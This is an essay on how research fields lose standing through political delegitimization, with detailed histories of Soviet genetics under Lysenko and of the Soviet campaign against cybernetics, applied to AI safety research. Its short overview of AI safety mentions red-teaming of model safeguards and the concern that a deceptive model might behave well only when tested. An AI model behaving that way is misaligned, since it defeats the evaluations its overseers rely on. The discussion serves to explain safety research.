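# How research fields are politically delegitimized, and what this implies for AI safety research

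## What political delegitimization is, and what AI safety research is

Political delegitimization of a research field means treating the whole field as unfit to be heard because of its supposed politics, motives or allegiance, regardless of its results. Psychologists who study long conflicts between peoples use the same word for placing a group outside accepted human norms, so that harsh treatment of it seems deserved. In science, the group is a discipline, and the harsh treatment consists of bans, dismissals, closed institutes, cut grants and withheld publications. These acts are collectively called suppression.

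In 1936 Bernhard Rust, the Nazi minister in charge of science and education, defended the removal of Marxist scholars from their posts. He wrote that they had been removed as followers of a political doctrine, not as representatives of science, and that the ideal of a value-free science had given them welcome cover for their plans. By this reasoning, scholars could not defend themselves by claiming neutrality, because the claim would confirm the charge. The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, cited Rust as an example of rulers who exclude scientists as "enemies of the state or church" while paying lip service to the norm of universalism, which they are breaking. This norm holds that scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria fixed in advance, regardless of the race, nationality, religion or class of the person making it.

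AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It is a young field with few funders and many critics. One way to judge what a political attack could do to it is to look at what such attacks have done to other fields.

### What it is confused with

A field can lose its standing because its claims fail. In 1775 the Académie des Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer consider perpetual motion machines. Its members had spent decades on such devices, which usually turned out to have hidden workings. Critics called the decision tyranny, but the Académie based it on the machines themselves, and one that clearly worked could have reopened the matter. Losing standing this way is a normal part of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) notes that philosophers agree far more about which doctrines are pseudoscience than about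 any general criterion for it, and that a doctrine once considered science can later become pseudoscience. No formula, then, will settle whether a field deserved to lose its standing.

Ordinary budget cuts differ from political delegitimization. Legislatures decide how much public money science gets, and they may move it between fields for reasons of cost or priority that imply nothing about the people who lose it. The Silencing Science Tracker, a public record of US government acts against science, counts canceled grants and reduced funding for existing programs but not refusals of new applications, according to the definitions reproduced by The Living Library. This is a workable rule of thumb because it focuses on whether officials have taken unusual steps to withdraw support, though an administration could still starve a field by turning down every new proposal.

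Criticism of a policy that researchers favor is not delegitimization either. A senator who thinks a licensing rule for AI companies would do more harm than good has made no claim about the experiments behind the proposal. The same goes for criticism of a field's priorities. Merton distinguished priorities from validity in a later footnote, replying to a 1948 Soviet editorial that called science "national in form and class in content." A society's culture may well influence which problems its scientists study, he wrote, but whether a claim is valid is not a matter of national taste.

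### Boundary-work, and the four steps from label to suppression

Politicians who attack a research field often borrow the methods scientists use to fight over standing among themselves. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) gave the name "boundary-work" to the effort to draw the line between science and non-science so as to gain authority or deny it to someone else. People do this by crediting science with selected characteristics and finding that a rival lacks them.

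Gieryn saw three occasions for it. One is expansion into territory that others hold. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist campaigning for public support of science, described science as practical and empirical when his rival was the Church, and as theoretical and pure when his rivals were engineers. Gieryn did not think Tyndall dishonest, because science is all of those things; Tyndall picked the description that suited the quarrel. Another occasion is the defense of autonomy. In August 1982 the US Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering meeting, on the grounds that the work might have military uses and that Soviet scientists were attending. A National Academy of Sciences panel answered such controls by separating basic university research, which it wanted left alone, from the technology that others made out of it. (The blocked papers are also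 a case of suppression without delegitimization, since the objection was to who might use the results.)

Boundary-work comes closest to political delegitimization in cases of monopoly, where insiders expel a competitor. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists drove out phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. They argued that its theories were too vague to test, and the philosopher William Hamilton reported measurements of the cerebellum that contradicted it. They also attacked the religious and political ambitions of its leading advocate, George Combe. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts refused phrenologists its lecture halls, and the British Association would not let him form a section. Phrenology was wrong, and a few of its ideas passed into physiological psychology without Combe. But the same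 exclusions would have worked just as well against a correct doctrine, and Gieryn's account of boundary-work offers no way to distinguish the two cases.

When a government or a party joins a dispute over a research field, the field goes from being labeled to being suppressed in four steps: naming, loss of posts and platforms, loss of money, and self-censorship. First, someone with authority applies a word such as "ideology," "fraud" or "foreign influence" to the whole field. Officials can then repeat the word without reading any of the field's papers. Researchers next lose posts and platforms, often because rectors, editors and conference organizers who have nothing against the field want to protect their institutions. Then funders treat the label as a reason to end or refuse grants.

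Researchers self-censor when, without any further order, they drop a topic or the words that might identify it because they have seen what happened to colleagues. This is usually called a chilling effect. *Trump's 'fear factor'*, an article from IDDP, an institute at George Washington University, quotes a prominent American health researcher who withheld their name for fear of losing funds: "The lived experience of a scientist right now is terrifying." Such testimony shows that the fear exists but not how common it is, which surveys of researchers have tried to measure. The Tracker's compilers warn that it is often hard to determine whether self-censorship is happening, or why.

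The order of the steps can vary, and a field may suffer one of them and escape the rest.

### A field that deserved to lose standing, and a test

Eugenics, the program of improving human populations by controlling who has children, lost its scientific standing in the United States for good reasons. Its main research center, the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, opened in 1910 and was funded for most of its existence by the Carnegie Institution of Washington. Garland Allen lists the work's faults in *Flaws in Eugenics Research*. Eugenicists traced the inheritance of traits they could not define, such as criminality and feeblemindedness, often using hearsay about relatives long dead. Charles Davenport, the office's founder, claimed that some families produced many naval officers because they carried a gene for "thalassophilia," or love of the sea. His colleague Harry Laughlin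 told a congressional committee that southern and eastern Europeans were heavily overrepresented in prisons and mental institutions. Laughlin had compared inmates counted in 1921, mainly in the northeastern states where those immigrants lived, with the 1910 national census, taken before many of the immigrants had arrived. His figures helped justify the immigration restrictions of 1924.

The criticism that helped close the office dealt with these faults. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan wrote in 1932 that accurate work on heredity was impossible without a clear definition of the trait. A committee of the American Neurological Association held that the same problem invalidated the earlier work from Cold Spring Harbor. The Carnegie Institution's outside reviewers noted that only close friends could know whether a person had a "sense of humor" or was given to "holding a grudge," and that even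 records of hair form were nearly worthless when an untrained observer had made them. The office was renamed the Genetics Record Office in July 1939, according to DNALC's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*, but Carnegie still withdrew its money and closed it that December. Allen writes that the critiques counted "among other factors," so the scientific faults may not have been the only reason for the closure.

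This episode differs from Rust's purge in that the attack addressed the field's results rather than its members' political allegiance, and the field could reply. Carnegie's reviewers named faults that better definitions and trained observers could have repaired, and the office kept working for seven years after Morgan's objection. The scholars Rust purged had lost their posts for their politics, and their defense counted as further evidence against them.

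Many cases are mixed, as phrenology was, so the test must be applied with care. It is fair to ask who pays for research, because funding can bias results, and a critic who finds a conflict of interest has a reason to read the work more closely. It becomes a problem when the critic cites the conflict instead of reading the work. Researchers may also have a formal right of reply but be unable to use it because they have lost their journal, laboratory or salary.

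### Three clocks

Claims about how long a field took to recover often disagree because people measure different periods. This report distinguishes three, all starting from the main act of suppression, such as a ban or a purge.

The end of a field's delegitimization can be dated in three ways. The earliest marker is the first permission to publish, when an editor or censor lets through work that the ban had covered. The next is official rehabilitation, when the authorities again permit or endorse the field under its own name. The last is recovery, when output, posts and training return to the level expected without interference. Recovery usually comes later than rehabilitation because a ministry can rehabilitate a field quickly but cannot quickly replace the teachers who left or the students they would have trained. Recovery is also the hardest of the three to date, because the expected level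 is an estimate and researchers in other countries have meanwhile made progress.

### What AI safety researchers do

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They concede that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, for work centered on catastrophic risks from future systems, and leave bias and privacy to AI ethics. Most political argument concerns the narrower field. Some of its researchers run evaluations, for instance to find out whether a model will explain how to make a dangerous chemical. Some do red-teaming, in which they pose as malicious users to try to break a model's safeguards. Others work on interpretability, examining a model's internal computations, because a system capable of deception might behave well only when tested. Alignment researchers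 try to train models to act as people intend. Some of them work on scalable oversight, which is the problem of supervising models that know more than their supervisors. In one proposed method, two copies of a model debate an answer, in the hope that a person who could not have checked the answer can still judge which copy won.

The field has grown quickly. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They found that safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, though the counts depend on the definition they gave the models. Silva and Oduro are also critics of the field, and the test above distinguishes two of their criticisms. They report that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race, which is a claim about the research that anyone can check and the researchers can answer. They also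 endorse Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's argument that much of the field's ancestry lies in eugenics. That is a charge about allegiance, and even if it is correct, it cannot show that any particular experiment is unsound.

Safety researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, in universities, and in government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. The companies pay their own staff, and much of the rest of the money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do good. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which spent more than $205 million on work related to transformative AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer's *The perils of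 AI safety's insularity*. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, lists only four grantmakers, one of them the UK AI Security Institute.

The field is small and close-knit, and much of it developed outside universities. Transformer describes researchers who publish on their own forums and share offices and friends with their funders. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues that found heavy reliance on trust and reputation and a risk of intellectual monoculture. These are reasonable things to criticize, but they also make it easy to attack the researchers' allegiances, because their ties are real and public.

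AI safety advocacy, which is separate from the research, consists of campaigning, lobbying and electoral spending for rules on AI. For example, measuring whether a model can help someone build a weapon is research, while paying for advertisements in support of a candidate who would make such measurements compulsory is advocacy. The two sometimes overlap, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini count proposals for governing AI as part of the research field, and connected people and funders often support both. Opponents of the advocacy may therefore target the research too.

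### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Archives are the best source on how suppression happens. They let historians establish who gave an order, when, and on what grounds, sometimes including grounds that officials did not disclose at the time. But the best-documented cases are few and come largely from dictatorships, where one leader's favor could decide the fate of a discipline.

Recent American cases are closer to the present situation of AI safety, but many of them have not ended, so nobody can say how long recovery will take. Lists of incidents also don't measure how much damage was done. The Sabin Center's *Silencing Science Tracker Revamped Amid Trump Administration's Attacks on Science* (2026) reports more than 700 entries since the election of November 2016, which shows that such incidents are frequent, but a deleted web page and a closed laboratory can each count as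 one entry.

Measuring the damage to a field requires statistics on papers, grants and careers, compared with those from similar fields that escaped delegitimization. The estimate is only as good as the comparison, and a count of papers will miss those that researchers were too frightened to begin.

Experiments can isolate the effect of a party cue, a signal of where a party or its leaders stand. Researchers show the same work to randomly assigned groups, with and without a party's name attached, and can attribute the difference in trust to the cue. This doesn't establish whether the effect lasts beyond the session or extends to the people who control budgets. Polls can track what Democrats and Republicans think about AI risk from year to year, but researchers can't tell from polls alone whether party leaders caused those opinions.

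The evidence on AI safety research is the public record of what officials, companies and campaigners had said and done by December 2026. This record can show whether people have begun naming the field as a political target and whether cuts to posts or funding have followed. Motives are harder to infer from it, and it covers too short a time to include a recovery.

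## Archival history: Soviet genetics, 1936 to 1965

The attack on Soviet genetics is the best-known case of a government suppressing a natural science, and one of the best documented. The Communist Party banned the field in August 1948, after twelve years of public argument, and did not fully restore it to teaching and research until after October 1964. Historians can now read the Politburo's minutes, Stalin's letters and the denunciations that scientists sent to party offices.

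### A strong field and a faster promise

In the 1920s Soviet genetics had a high reputation abroad. Nikolai Vavilov, a plant geneticist, collected seeds in about 50 countries and set up breeding stations across the Soviet Union. In 1929 he became president of the new Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences (the agricultural academy). More than 2,000 people attended a congress of geneticists and breeders in Leningrad that January (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, 2019). The government supported this work because it expected better crops.

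That expectation became dangerous when Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms. About 6 million people died in the famine of 1932 and 1933, and officials wanted results at once. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, offered them. He chilled the seed of winter cereals so that farmers could sow it in spring, a technique known as vernalization, and said that yields would rise sharply. Botanists had known about the effect since the nineteenth century but had seen no gain in yield. Several leading specialists called the method promising in 1929 and advised thorough tests, but in 1931 the authorities ordered farms to use it. Lysenko also said he could produce new crop varieties in two or three years, while geneticists were offering them in four or five.

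Scientists helped Lysenko rise. Vavilov praised vernalization at the 1932 International Genetics Congress in Ithaca, New York, because it might let him make plants from different parts of the world flower at the same time so he could cross them. According to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov (2017), in *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*, agricultural officials turned this laboratory method into a national farming campaign.

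By 1935 vernalization had proved laborious, and it sometimes stopped seeds from germinating. Lysenko blamed enemies for these problems. In his memoir *Difficult Years of Soviet Biology* (1993), the cytologist V. Ya. Aleksandrov quotes him telling a congress of collective farmers in February 1935 that a class enemy is always an enemy, scientist or not. With the philosopher Isaak Prezent, Lysenko built a general theory called "Michurinist biology," named after Ivan Michurin, a popular plant breeder who died that year. According to the theory, genes do not exist, and growers can change a plant's heredity by changing its surroundings.

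### Debates, purges and Vavilov's arrest

In December 1936 the agricultural academy spent a week debating genetics. DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov write that Lysenko's opponents had pressed for the debate because his growing influence alarmed them, while Aleksandrov describes it as staged to crush them. Vavilov, Hermann Muller (a visiting American geneticist) and others criticized Lysenko's theory and his experimental methods. Lysenko's side called genetics "foreign," "bourgeois," "fascist," "practically useless" and "idealistic." "Idealistic" was a serious charge because the state's official philosophy was materialism, and the word put genes in the same class as religion. The charge of fascism drew on the fact that some Soviet geneticists had worked on eugenics before the government banned it in 1930.

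The geneticists replied partly in their opponents' terms, arguing that Mendel's laws were consistent with materialism, with mixed results. DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov report that the academy gave genetics considerable new funds, but the Politburo postponed the International Genetics Congress planned for Moscow in August 1937, which then moved to Edinburgh.

During Stalin's Great Purge, the state shot 12 of the agricultural academy's 52 full members between 1936 and 1938, including the president who had succeeded Vavilov. Lysenko became president in 1938. The purge killed people throughout Soviet institutions, so it is hard to say how many of the 12 died because of the quarrel over heredity.

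Party philosophers presided over another debate in October 1939. Stalin had made his pact with Hitler two months earlier, so Lysenko stopped calling genetics fascist, although the science had not changed. For the same reason, the geneticists said less about the antifascism of their British and American colleagues. The philosophers rebuked Lysenko for using his official positions against his opponents but endorsed his complaint that genetics was impractical and anti-Darwinist.

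In June 1939 Lysenko and Prezent complained to the head of government, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov was giving the impression that the Soviet Union persecuted science. Vavilov's protest became part of the case against him, much as Rust had held the neutrality of Marxist scholars in Germany against them. The secret police arrested Vavilov in August 1940, and he died of starvation in a Saratov prison in early 1943. Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics, and by the end of 1940 he and his allies ran nearly every important genetics center in the agricultural academy and the Academy of Sciences. But schools and universities kept teaching genetics, and biologists kept criticizing Lysenko, for another eight years.

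### The geneticists' counter-offensive, 1945 to 1947

The wartime alliance with Britain and the United States made foreign support useful to Soviet geneticists. Anton Zhebrak, a plant geneticist who held a post in the party's propaganda department, wrote to the Central Committee that Lysenko's monopoly was damaging the reputation of Soviet science among the Allies. He also asked Western geneticists to open a "second front" against Lysenko. They responded with more than a dozen articles and reviews and a book-length analysis of Lysenko's research. Theodosius Dobzhansky, a Russian-born geneticist in New York, translated Lysenko's treatise on heredity so that his colleagues could judge it. The word "Lysenkoism" dates from this campaign. In 1946 the Academy of Sciences elected the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin over Lysenko's objections and began planning an institute for Dubinin.

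Then the alliance broke up, and from the summer of 1947 the geneticists' foreign friendships looked like disloyalty. They had gained a great deal from foreign support, but they could not undo it once it counted against them. *Dear Teacher*, in *Time*, reported that *Pravda* had denounced Zhebrak for admitting in the American journal *Science* that many Russian geneticists still upheld Mendel's laws.

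Lysenko had meanwhile found a project that interested Stalin personally. Late in 1946 Stalin gave him 200 grams of seed from a branching wheat, and Lysenko promised 15,000 kilograms per hectare when ordinary wheat yielded 700 or 800. The country was suffering another famine, which killed about 2 million people. On October 27, 1947, Lysenko wrote to Stalin about the wheat and asked for official action against the geneticists. Stalin answered four days later that Michurin's concept was the only scientific one in biology. "The future belongs to Michurin," he wrote. The letter was private, and Lysenko's critics continued to treat the question as open at two conferences that winter.

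### From a lecture to a ban, April to August 1948

Yuri Zhdanov also thought the matter was open. He was a recent graduate who headed the science section of the propaganda department, and his father, Andrei Zhdanov, was the Politburo member in charge of ideology. On April 10, 1948, he told a meeting of party lecturers that the quarrel was between two schools of Soviet biology, not between Soviet and bourgeois science. He said that each school had real achievements, but that Lysenko had done damage by suppressing other approaches. He presented this as his own opinion and had not secured approval from above, as Kojevnikov shows in *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work* (1998), drawing on the party's archives.

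Lysenko was not invited to the lecture but listened in secret. He was the most powerful man in Soviet biology, yet in a letter to Stalin a week later he presented himself as a loyal outsider under attack from the authorities. In another letter he offered to resign as president of the academy. In June, Stalin told the Politburo that he was unhappy with the lecture.

In the *Zhdanov Letter to the Central Committee* (1948), dated July 10, the younger Zhdanov apologized for having tried to reconcile the two sides, when "in science, as in politics, principles do not reconcile themselves but conquer." He also apologized for having looked for "the rational seed" in his opponents' views. He was now on record as Lysenko's supporter, though in the same letter he complained that Lysenko had bred no important crop varieties and was running the academy badly.

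On July 15 the Politburo considered issuing a resolution on biology in the party's name but decided against it. Instead, it let Lysenko give the agricultural academy a report, which Stalin edited himself. It also approved a batch of new academy members from Lysenko's side.

The session opened on July 31 before about 700 people. Most of Lysenko's opponents outside the academy had not heard of it in time, and the geneticist Iosif Rapoport had trouble getting into the building. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. For a week Lysenko kept quiet about the party's position, and some attendees still believed that the party would not decide a scientific matter. On August 7, the last day, *Pravda* printed Zhdanov's apology. Lysenko began his closing speech by answering a note about the party's view: "the Central Committee of the Party has examined my report and approved it" (*Lysenko on the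 Situation in Biological Science*, 1948). The transcript records a standing ovation.

Three of the eight defenders recanted at once. One of them, the botanist P. M. Zhukovskii, insisted in his *Recantation* (1949) that he had decided to recant late the night before, without knowing that Zhdanov's letter was about to appear. Zhebrak wrote to *Pravda* that as a party member he could not keep "views which have been recognized as erroneous." Only Rapoport refused to recant. The party expelled him, and he did not return to science for about ten years.

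### How a dispute became a ban

Lysenko had attacked genetics for twelve years without getting it banned. Kojevnikov attributes his success at the August session to the kind of meeting it was. Party members were familiar with the *diskussiia*, in which they could disagree openly about a question the leadership had not yet settled, and with the party congress, where a vote ended the argument and the losing side had to stop. Lysenko's allies ran the August session like a congress. When Zhukovskii asked for another free discussion somewhere else, one of them replied that the discussion had finished back in 1939 and that the geneticists had been engaged in factionalism ever since. After the vote, anyone who went on defending genes was disobeying the party, which administrators could deal with without knowing any biology.

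The labels "bourgeois" and "idealist" made this easier. Aleksandrov recalls that critics no longer had to compare experimental results. They only had to show that a geneticist had contradicted a quotation from Michurin, Lenin or Stalin, so philosophers with no training in biology could claim to refute Mendel. According to Vinarski's *The Lysenkoist "Philosophy of History"* (2025), Lysenko's followers also rewrote the history of the subject as a struggle between a progressive materialist line and a reactionary idealist one. That left no respectable middle position like the one Zhdanov had tried to take in April. The cold war also made the division geographic, because Mendel's laws were taught in the West.

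The Central Committee's secretariat began replacing the heads of agricultural and biological institutions on August 9. Two weeks later the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, ordered the dismissal of everyone who had "actively fought against Michurinists" and told universities to rebuild their teaching and research around the new doctrine. Institutions destroyed textbooks and mutant strains, which were harder to replace than the books. But the secretariat rejected a proposal to remove biology books from public libraries.

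The Academy of Sciences lost fewer people than the universities did. Its president, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, who was Nikolai's brother, publicly endorsed Lysenko's ideas and promised to eliminate "reactionary-idealistic biology." In return, the party let the academy carry out its own purge. Vavilov wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful."

The number of people the ban hurt depends on what one counts. Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics, gave the most precise figure, reporting that 127 teachers, 66 of them professors, lost their jobs in the autumn of 1948. Kojevnikov, citing the ministry's files, instead counts more than a hundred professors. Strunnikov's larger figure, "several thousands," combines dismissals, demotions and removals from leadership. Borinskaya and colleagues quote it without a breakdown, and it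 is best taken as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Historians have only minimum figures for the earlier arrests. At Vavilov's plant institute, at least 10 leading researchers were shot or died in prison, 12 survived long terms of prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their posts after his arrest. Nobody has a reliable total for geneticists killed in the Great Purge. These figures also exclude the biologists who kept their jobs by renouncing what they believed.

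Some genetics research continued covertly. The wheat breeder Pavel Luk'yanenko used genetic methods to produce a rust-resistant, high-yielding variety, then credited it to Michurin at the August session. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA appeared in Russian in an obscure book on nucleotide chemistry, which sold out immediately, according to an essay by Robert M. Young.

### Did ideology doom genetics?

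For decades, the prevailing explanation was that a totalitarian state wanted to subordinate science to its ideology, and that genetics contradicted that ideology. One difficulty is that Lysenko also had supporters in Britain, France, Japan and the United States, where no party could compel agreement. Rychkov raises this point in *To You Alone I Turn with My Pain* (2021), a Russian study of scientists' letters to Soviet leaders.

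Nikolai Krementsov, who studied the postwar years, by contrast found no sign that the party leadership of 1945 to 1947 had a special bias against genetics or a particular preference for Lysenko. The leadership decided science policy according to its domestic and foreign priorities at the time, and rival groups of scientists used those priorities to pursue their own aims. Geneticists did well while the leadership wanted good relations with the West and lost when it no longer did.

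The history of linguistics supports him. The followers of Nikolai Marr, who had died in 1934, taught that language was a product of social class, which gave them Marxist credentials as good as Lysenko's. They copied Lysenko's campaign, even the title of his report, and by early 1950 they had silenced most of the country's traditional linguists. That April, Georgian party leaders introduced Stalin to Arnold Chikobava, one of the few still resisting. Stalin commissioned an article from him, opened a debate in *Pravda* and then joined it himself, against Marr. Conventional comparative linguistics became official doctrine, and Marr's leading followers lost their administrative posts. Biology and linguistics were among five fields in which the party settled a dispute in these years. Siegelbaum, in *Lysenkoism in Biology*, stresses that the experts could not know beforehand which faction would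 win.

Borinskaya and colleagues argue that genetics had no real chance. Lysenko "was guaranteed to win," they write, because Stalin believed that organisms inherit acquired traits, needed someone to blame for the famine, and suspected anyone with Western friends. Their best evidence is Stalin's letter of October 1947, which shows that he had taken a side nine months before the session. The contest was therefore less even than it looked to the participants. But Krementsov's claim concerns the whole leadership, mostly in the years before that letter. Six months after it, the official responsible for science evidently didn't know what Stalin thought.

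Stalin's support for Lysenko was not permanent either. According to Yuri Zhdanov's memoirs, which Rychkov cites, Stalin told his deputy Georgy Malenkov in the summer of 1952 to break Lysenko's monopoly. Malenkov's commission included Lysenko and his supporters, and nothing came of it. On the whole, the evidence favors Krementsov's account for the period up to the autumn of 1947 and that of Borinskaya and colleagues for the months after it. The disputants used ideological arguments throughout, but ideology did not determine who won.

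Ideology also does not explain why biology suffered more than physics, which faced similar accusations but whose planned 1949 conference never took place. Aleksandrov suggests two practical reasons: the authorities were desperate about agriculture and ready to trust anyone who promised a remedy, and it is easier to pass for an expert in biology than in physics or mathematics.

### The way back, 1952 to 1965

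Open criticism of Lysenko returned to print in 1952, four years after the ban, when Stalin allowed a botanical journal to publish an attack on Lysenko's theory of species. Its author, Nikolai Turbin, held a Leningrad chair that had belonged to a geneticist dismissed in 1948. Genetics remained under suspicion.

After Stalin's death in March 1953, many biologists wrote to the new leaders, which took courage. One told Nikita Khrushchev that after an earlier letter, a party official had asked him whether he meant to repent. When the biologist said no, a secret police officer came to collect his personnel file, and he lost his job. Dubinin and others attached long analyses of Lysenko's failed farming schemes but seldom received an answer.

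In October 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a joint letter demanding an end to Lysenko's domination of biology. Aleksandrov and two other biologists wrote it and collected the signatures. Borinskaya and colleagues report that the signatories of this "letter of three hundred" included leaders of the nuclear and space programs and the physicists Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and Vitaly Ginzburg, all future Nobel laureates. The government depended on these men and could hardly call them enemies of Soviet science. Khrushchev reportedly called the letter outrageous, but Lysenko gave up the presidency of the agricultural academy in 1956. Soviet readers first saw the text of the letter in 1989.

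Physicists and chemists also gave the geneticists somewhere to work. In 1956 and 1957 several physics institutes of the Academy of Sciences set up genetics laboratories, outside the control of the biologists who ran the official discipline. Rapoport worked at the Institute of Chemical Physics under the chemist Nikolai Semenov. The Academy also founded an Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, in Siberia, with Dubinin as its first director. These arrangements protected research better than teaching, because a laboratory in a physics institute could employ geneticists but not train the country's schoolteachers, doctors and agronomists.

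Like Stalin, Khrushchev fell for Lysenko's promises of large increases in yields. Lysenko stayed on as his personal adviser on agriculture and in 1961 regained the academy presidency for about a year. Criticizing him was still risky. China, which had followed Moscow into Michurinist biology, had already officially rehabilitated genetics in 1956.

Genetics returned to the curriculum after the Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964, about 16 years after the August session. Lysenko lost control of the Institute of Genetics in 1965. But his followers, whom the ban had promoted, went on running agricultural colleges and training students, and Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the August session, was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. The authorities also discouraged people from asking how the affair had happened. The biologist Zhores Medvedev wrote a history of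 it that circulated underground, and after it appeared in English the authorities confined him in a psychiatric hospital and later expelled him from the country, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*.

Teaching suffered longest. Leningrad University rehired some of its dismissed biologists between 1953 and 1955 and offered lectures on genetics from 1955, but the first genetics textbook since the ban, by Mikhail Lobashev, did not come out until 1963. Sources disagree about when the gap in teaching began. Young repeats accounts that no genetics textbook appeared between 1938 and the early 1960s and that generations of medical students learned no genetics at all, whereas Borinskaya and colleagues say that schools and universities taught the subject until 1948. Either way, a lecturer appointed in 1965 had probably studied from Lysenko's books. Borinskaya and colleagues think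 the effects persist, noting that the Russian writers who now defend Lysenko learned biology from his followers' textbooks.

### What the archives can prove about causes

The archives show the order of events in 1948 very clearly, but the motives are much less clear. The Politburo decided Lysenko's case in the same weeks that Andrei Zhdanov lost power to Malenkov. The lecture Zhdanov's son Yuri gave criticizing Lysenko may have contributed to his father's fall, or his father's decline may have left Yuri exposed. Kojevnikov thinks it is still hard to tell which, and the officials involved later gave contradictory accounts.

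The language of the documents also makes motives hard to infer. Scientists who wanted the party's help had to describe their quarrels in its vocabulary, and the leadership presented every important decision as the consequence of some high principle. A file full of complaints about idealism is therefore good evidence of what the writers thought would persuade their readers, but poor evidence of why they acted.

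Chance also mattered, though it is the hardest cause to document. Kojevnikov argues that nobody could have predicted which of the thousands of letters sent to Stalin would reach and influence him. Two of Lysenko's did so within six months. Both letters survive in the archives, but we cannot learn from them what would have happened to genetics if a secretary had filed the second one instead of passing it to Stalin.

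The written records are also weak evidence of why so many people gave in. The verbatim record contains the recantations but no reliable account of the reasons for them, so historians depend on people's memories. The zoologist Yuri Polyanskii, who lost his post as head of Leningrad University after the session, told an audience there in 1987 that people had been afraid of incriminating their friends under torture, not afraid for themselves.

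## Archival history: Soviet cybernetics, 1950 to the 1970s

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, introduced it in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its last action and uses the error to correct the next one, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Wiener and his colleagues also compared the brain to the new electronic computers, because a neuron either fires or does not, just as a switch is on or off. They thought the same principles might apply to societies. Soviet writers began attacking the field in 1950, less than two years after the Communist Party banned genetics, but historians have found no sign that Stalin ordered the attacks.

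### The campaign, text by text

In January 1950 the cover of *Time* showed a computer in naval uniform, with the line "Can Man Build a Superman?" The machine was Harvard's Mark III, built for the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance and described in the magazine's article *The Thinking Machine*. Boris Agapov, science editor of the Soviet newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, answered in May with "Mark III, a Calculator." He mocked the capitalists' "sweet dream" of replacing workers, and soldiers who might refuse to fight, with obedient robots, and he counted Wiener among the West's "charlatans and obscurantists." According to T-invariant's *How the USSR missed the IT revolution* (2023), however, Agapov never used the word "cybernetics" and admitted that he knew no details about Wiener.

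After the article appeared, Soviet research libraries withdrew Wiener's book from general circulation. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, writes that apparently only secret military libraries kept copies. Later critics would have had trouble getting the book even if they had wanted to read it, and their readers could not check their claims about it.

The psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky wrote the next two attacks. In the first, published in the 1951 collection *Against the Philosophizing Henchmen of American and English Imperialism*, he treated cybernetics as a kind of "semantic idealism," the supposed Western error of reducing thought to operations with signs. He had come across the field in an American journal of semantics and apparently took it for a branch of semantics. His second article, "Cybernetics—a 'Science' of Obscurantists," ran in *Literaturnaya Gazeta* in 1952.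 Other periodicals then published articles with titles such as "The Science of Modern Slaveholders."

The attacks continued after Stalin died in March 1953. That October the philosophy journal *Voprosy filosofii* printed *Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?*, signed "Materialist." The article began by ridiculing bourgeois sociologists who made a fetish of technology. In 1954 a new edition of the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* defined cybernetics as "a reactionary pseudoscience that appeared in the U.S.A. after World War II." The label now had the authority of a reference work, although the campaign had consisted of only about ten publications.

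### How the label spread without an order

In *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (*Nautilus*, 2015), Slava Gerovitch, a historian of Soviet science at MIT, explains the campaign by the incentives of the people who wrote it. Journalists had to fill quotas for anti-American propaganda, and a computer in uniform was good material. Nobody had commissioned Agapov's article, but people in the Soviet press were used to looking for hints of the official line and took the article for one. Yaroshevsky, who had not read Wiener, drew largely on Agapov, and later critics drew on both.

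Soviet critics of cybernetics copied one another and could add little except emphasis, so their charges grew more extreme. Gerovitch calls this the "serial reproduction of criticism" in his history of the field, *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002). Wiener had remarked in passing that "information is information, not matter or energy." Critics turned this into a claim that information had nothing to do with matter or consciousness, and then into proof that cybernetics led straight to religion. Wiener had also warned that computers would devalue the human brain as industrial machines had devalued the human arm. He meant this as a criticism of societies based on buying and selling, but Yaroshevsky wrote that "semanticists-cannibals" had concluded from it that most of humanity must be exterminated.

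The critics disagreed about what was wrong with cybernetics. They called it idealistic, as Lysenko's side had called genetics, but also mechanistic, for treating living things as machines. They called it both utopian and dystopian. This inconsistency is modest evidence for Gerovitch's account, because an office directing the campaign would probably have chosen one line of criticism.

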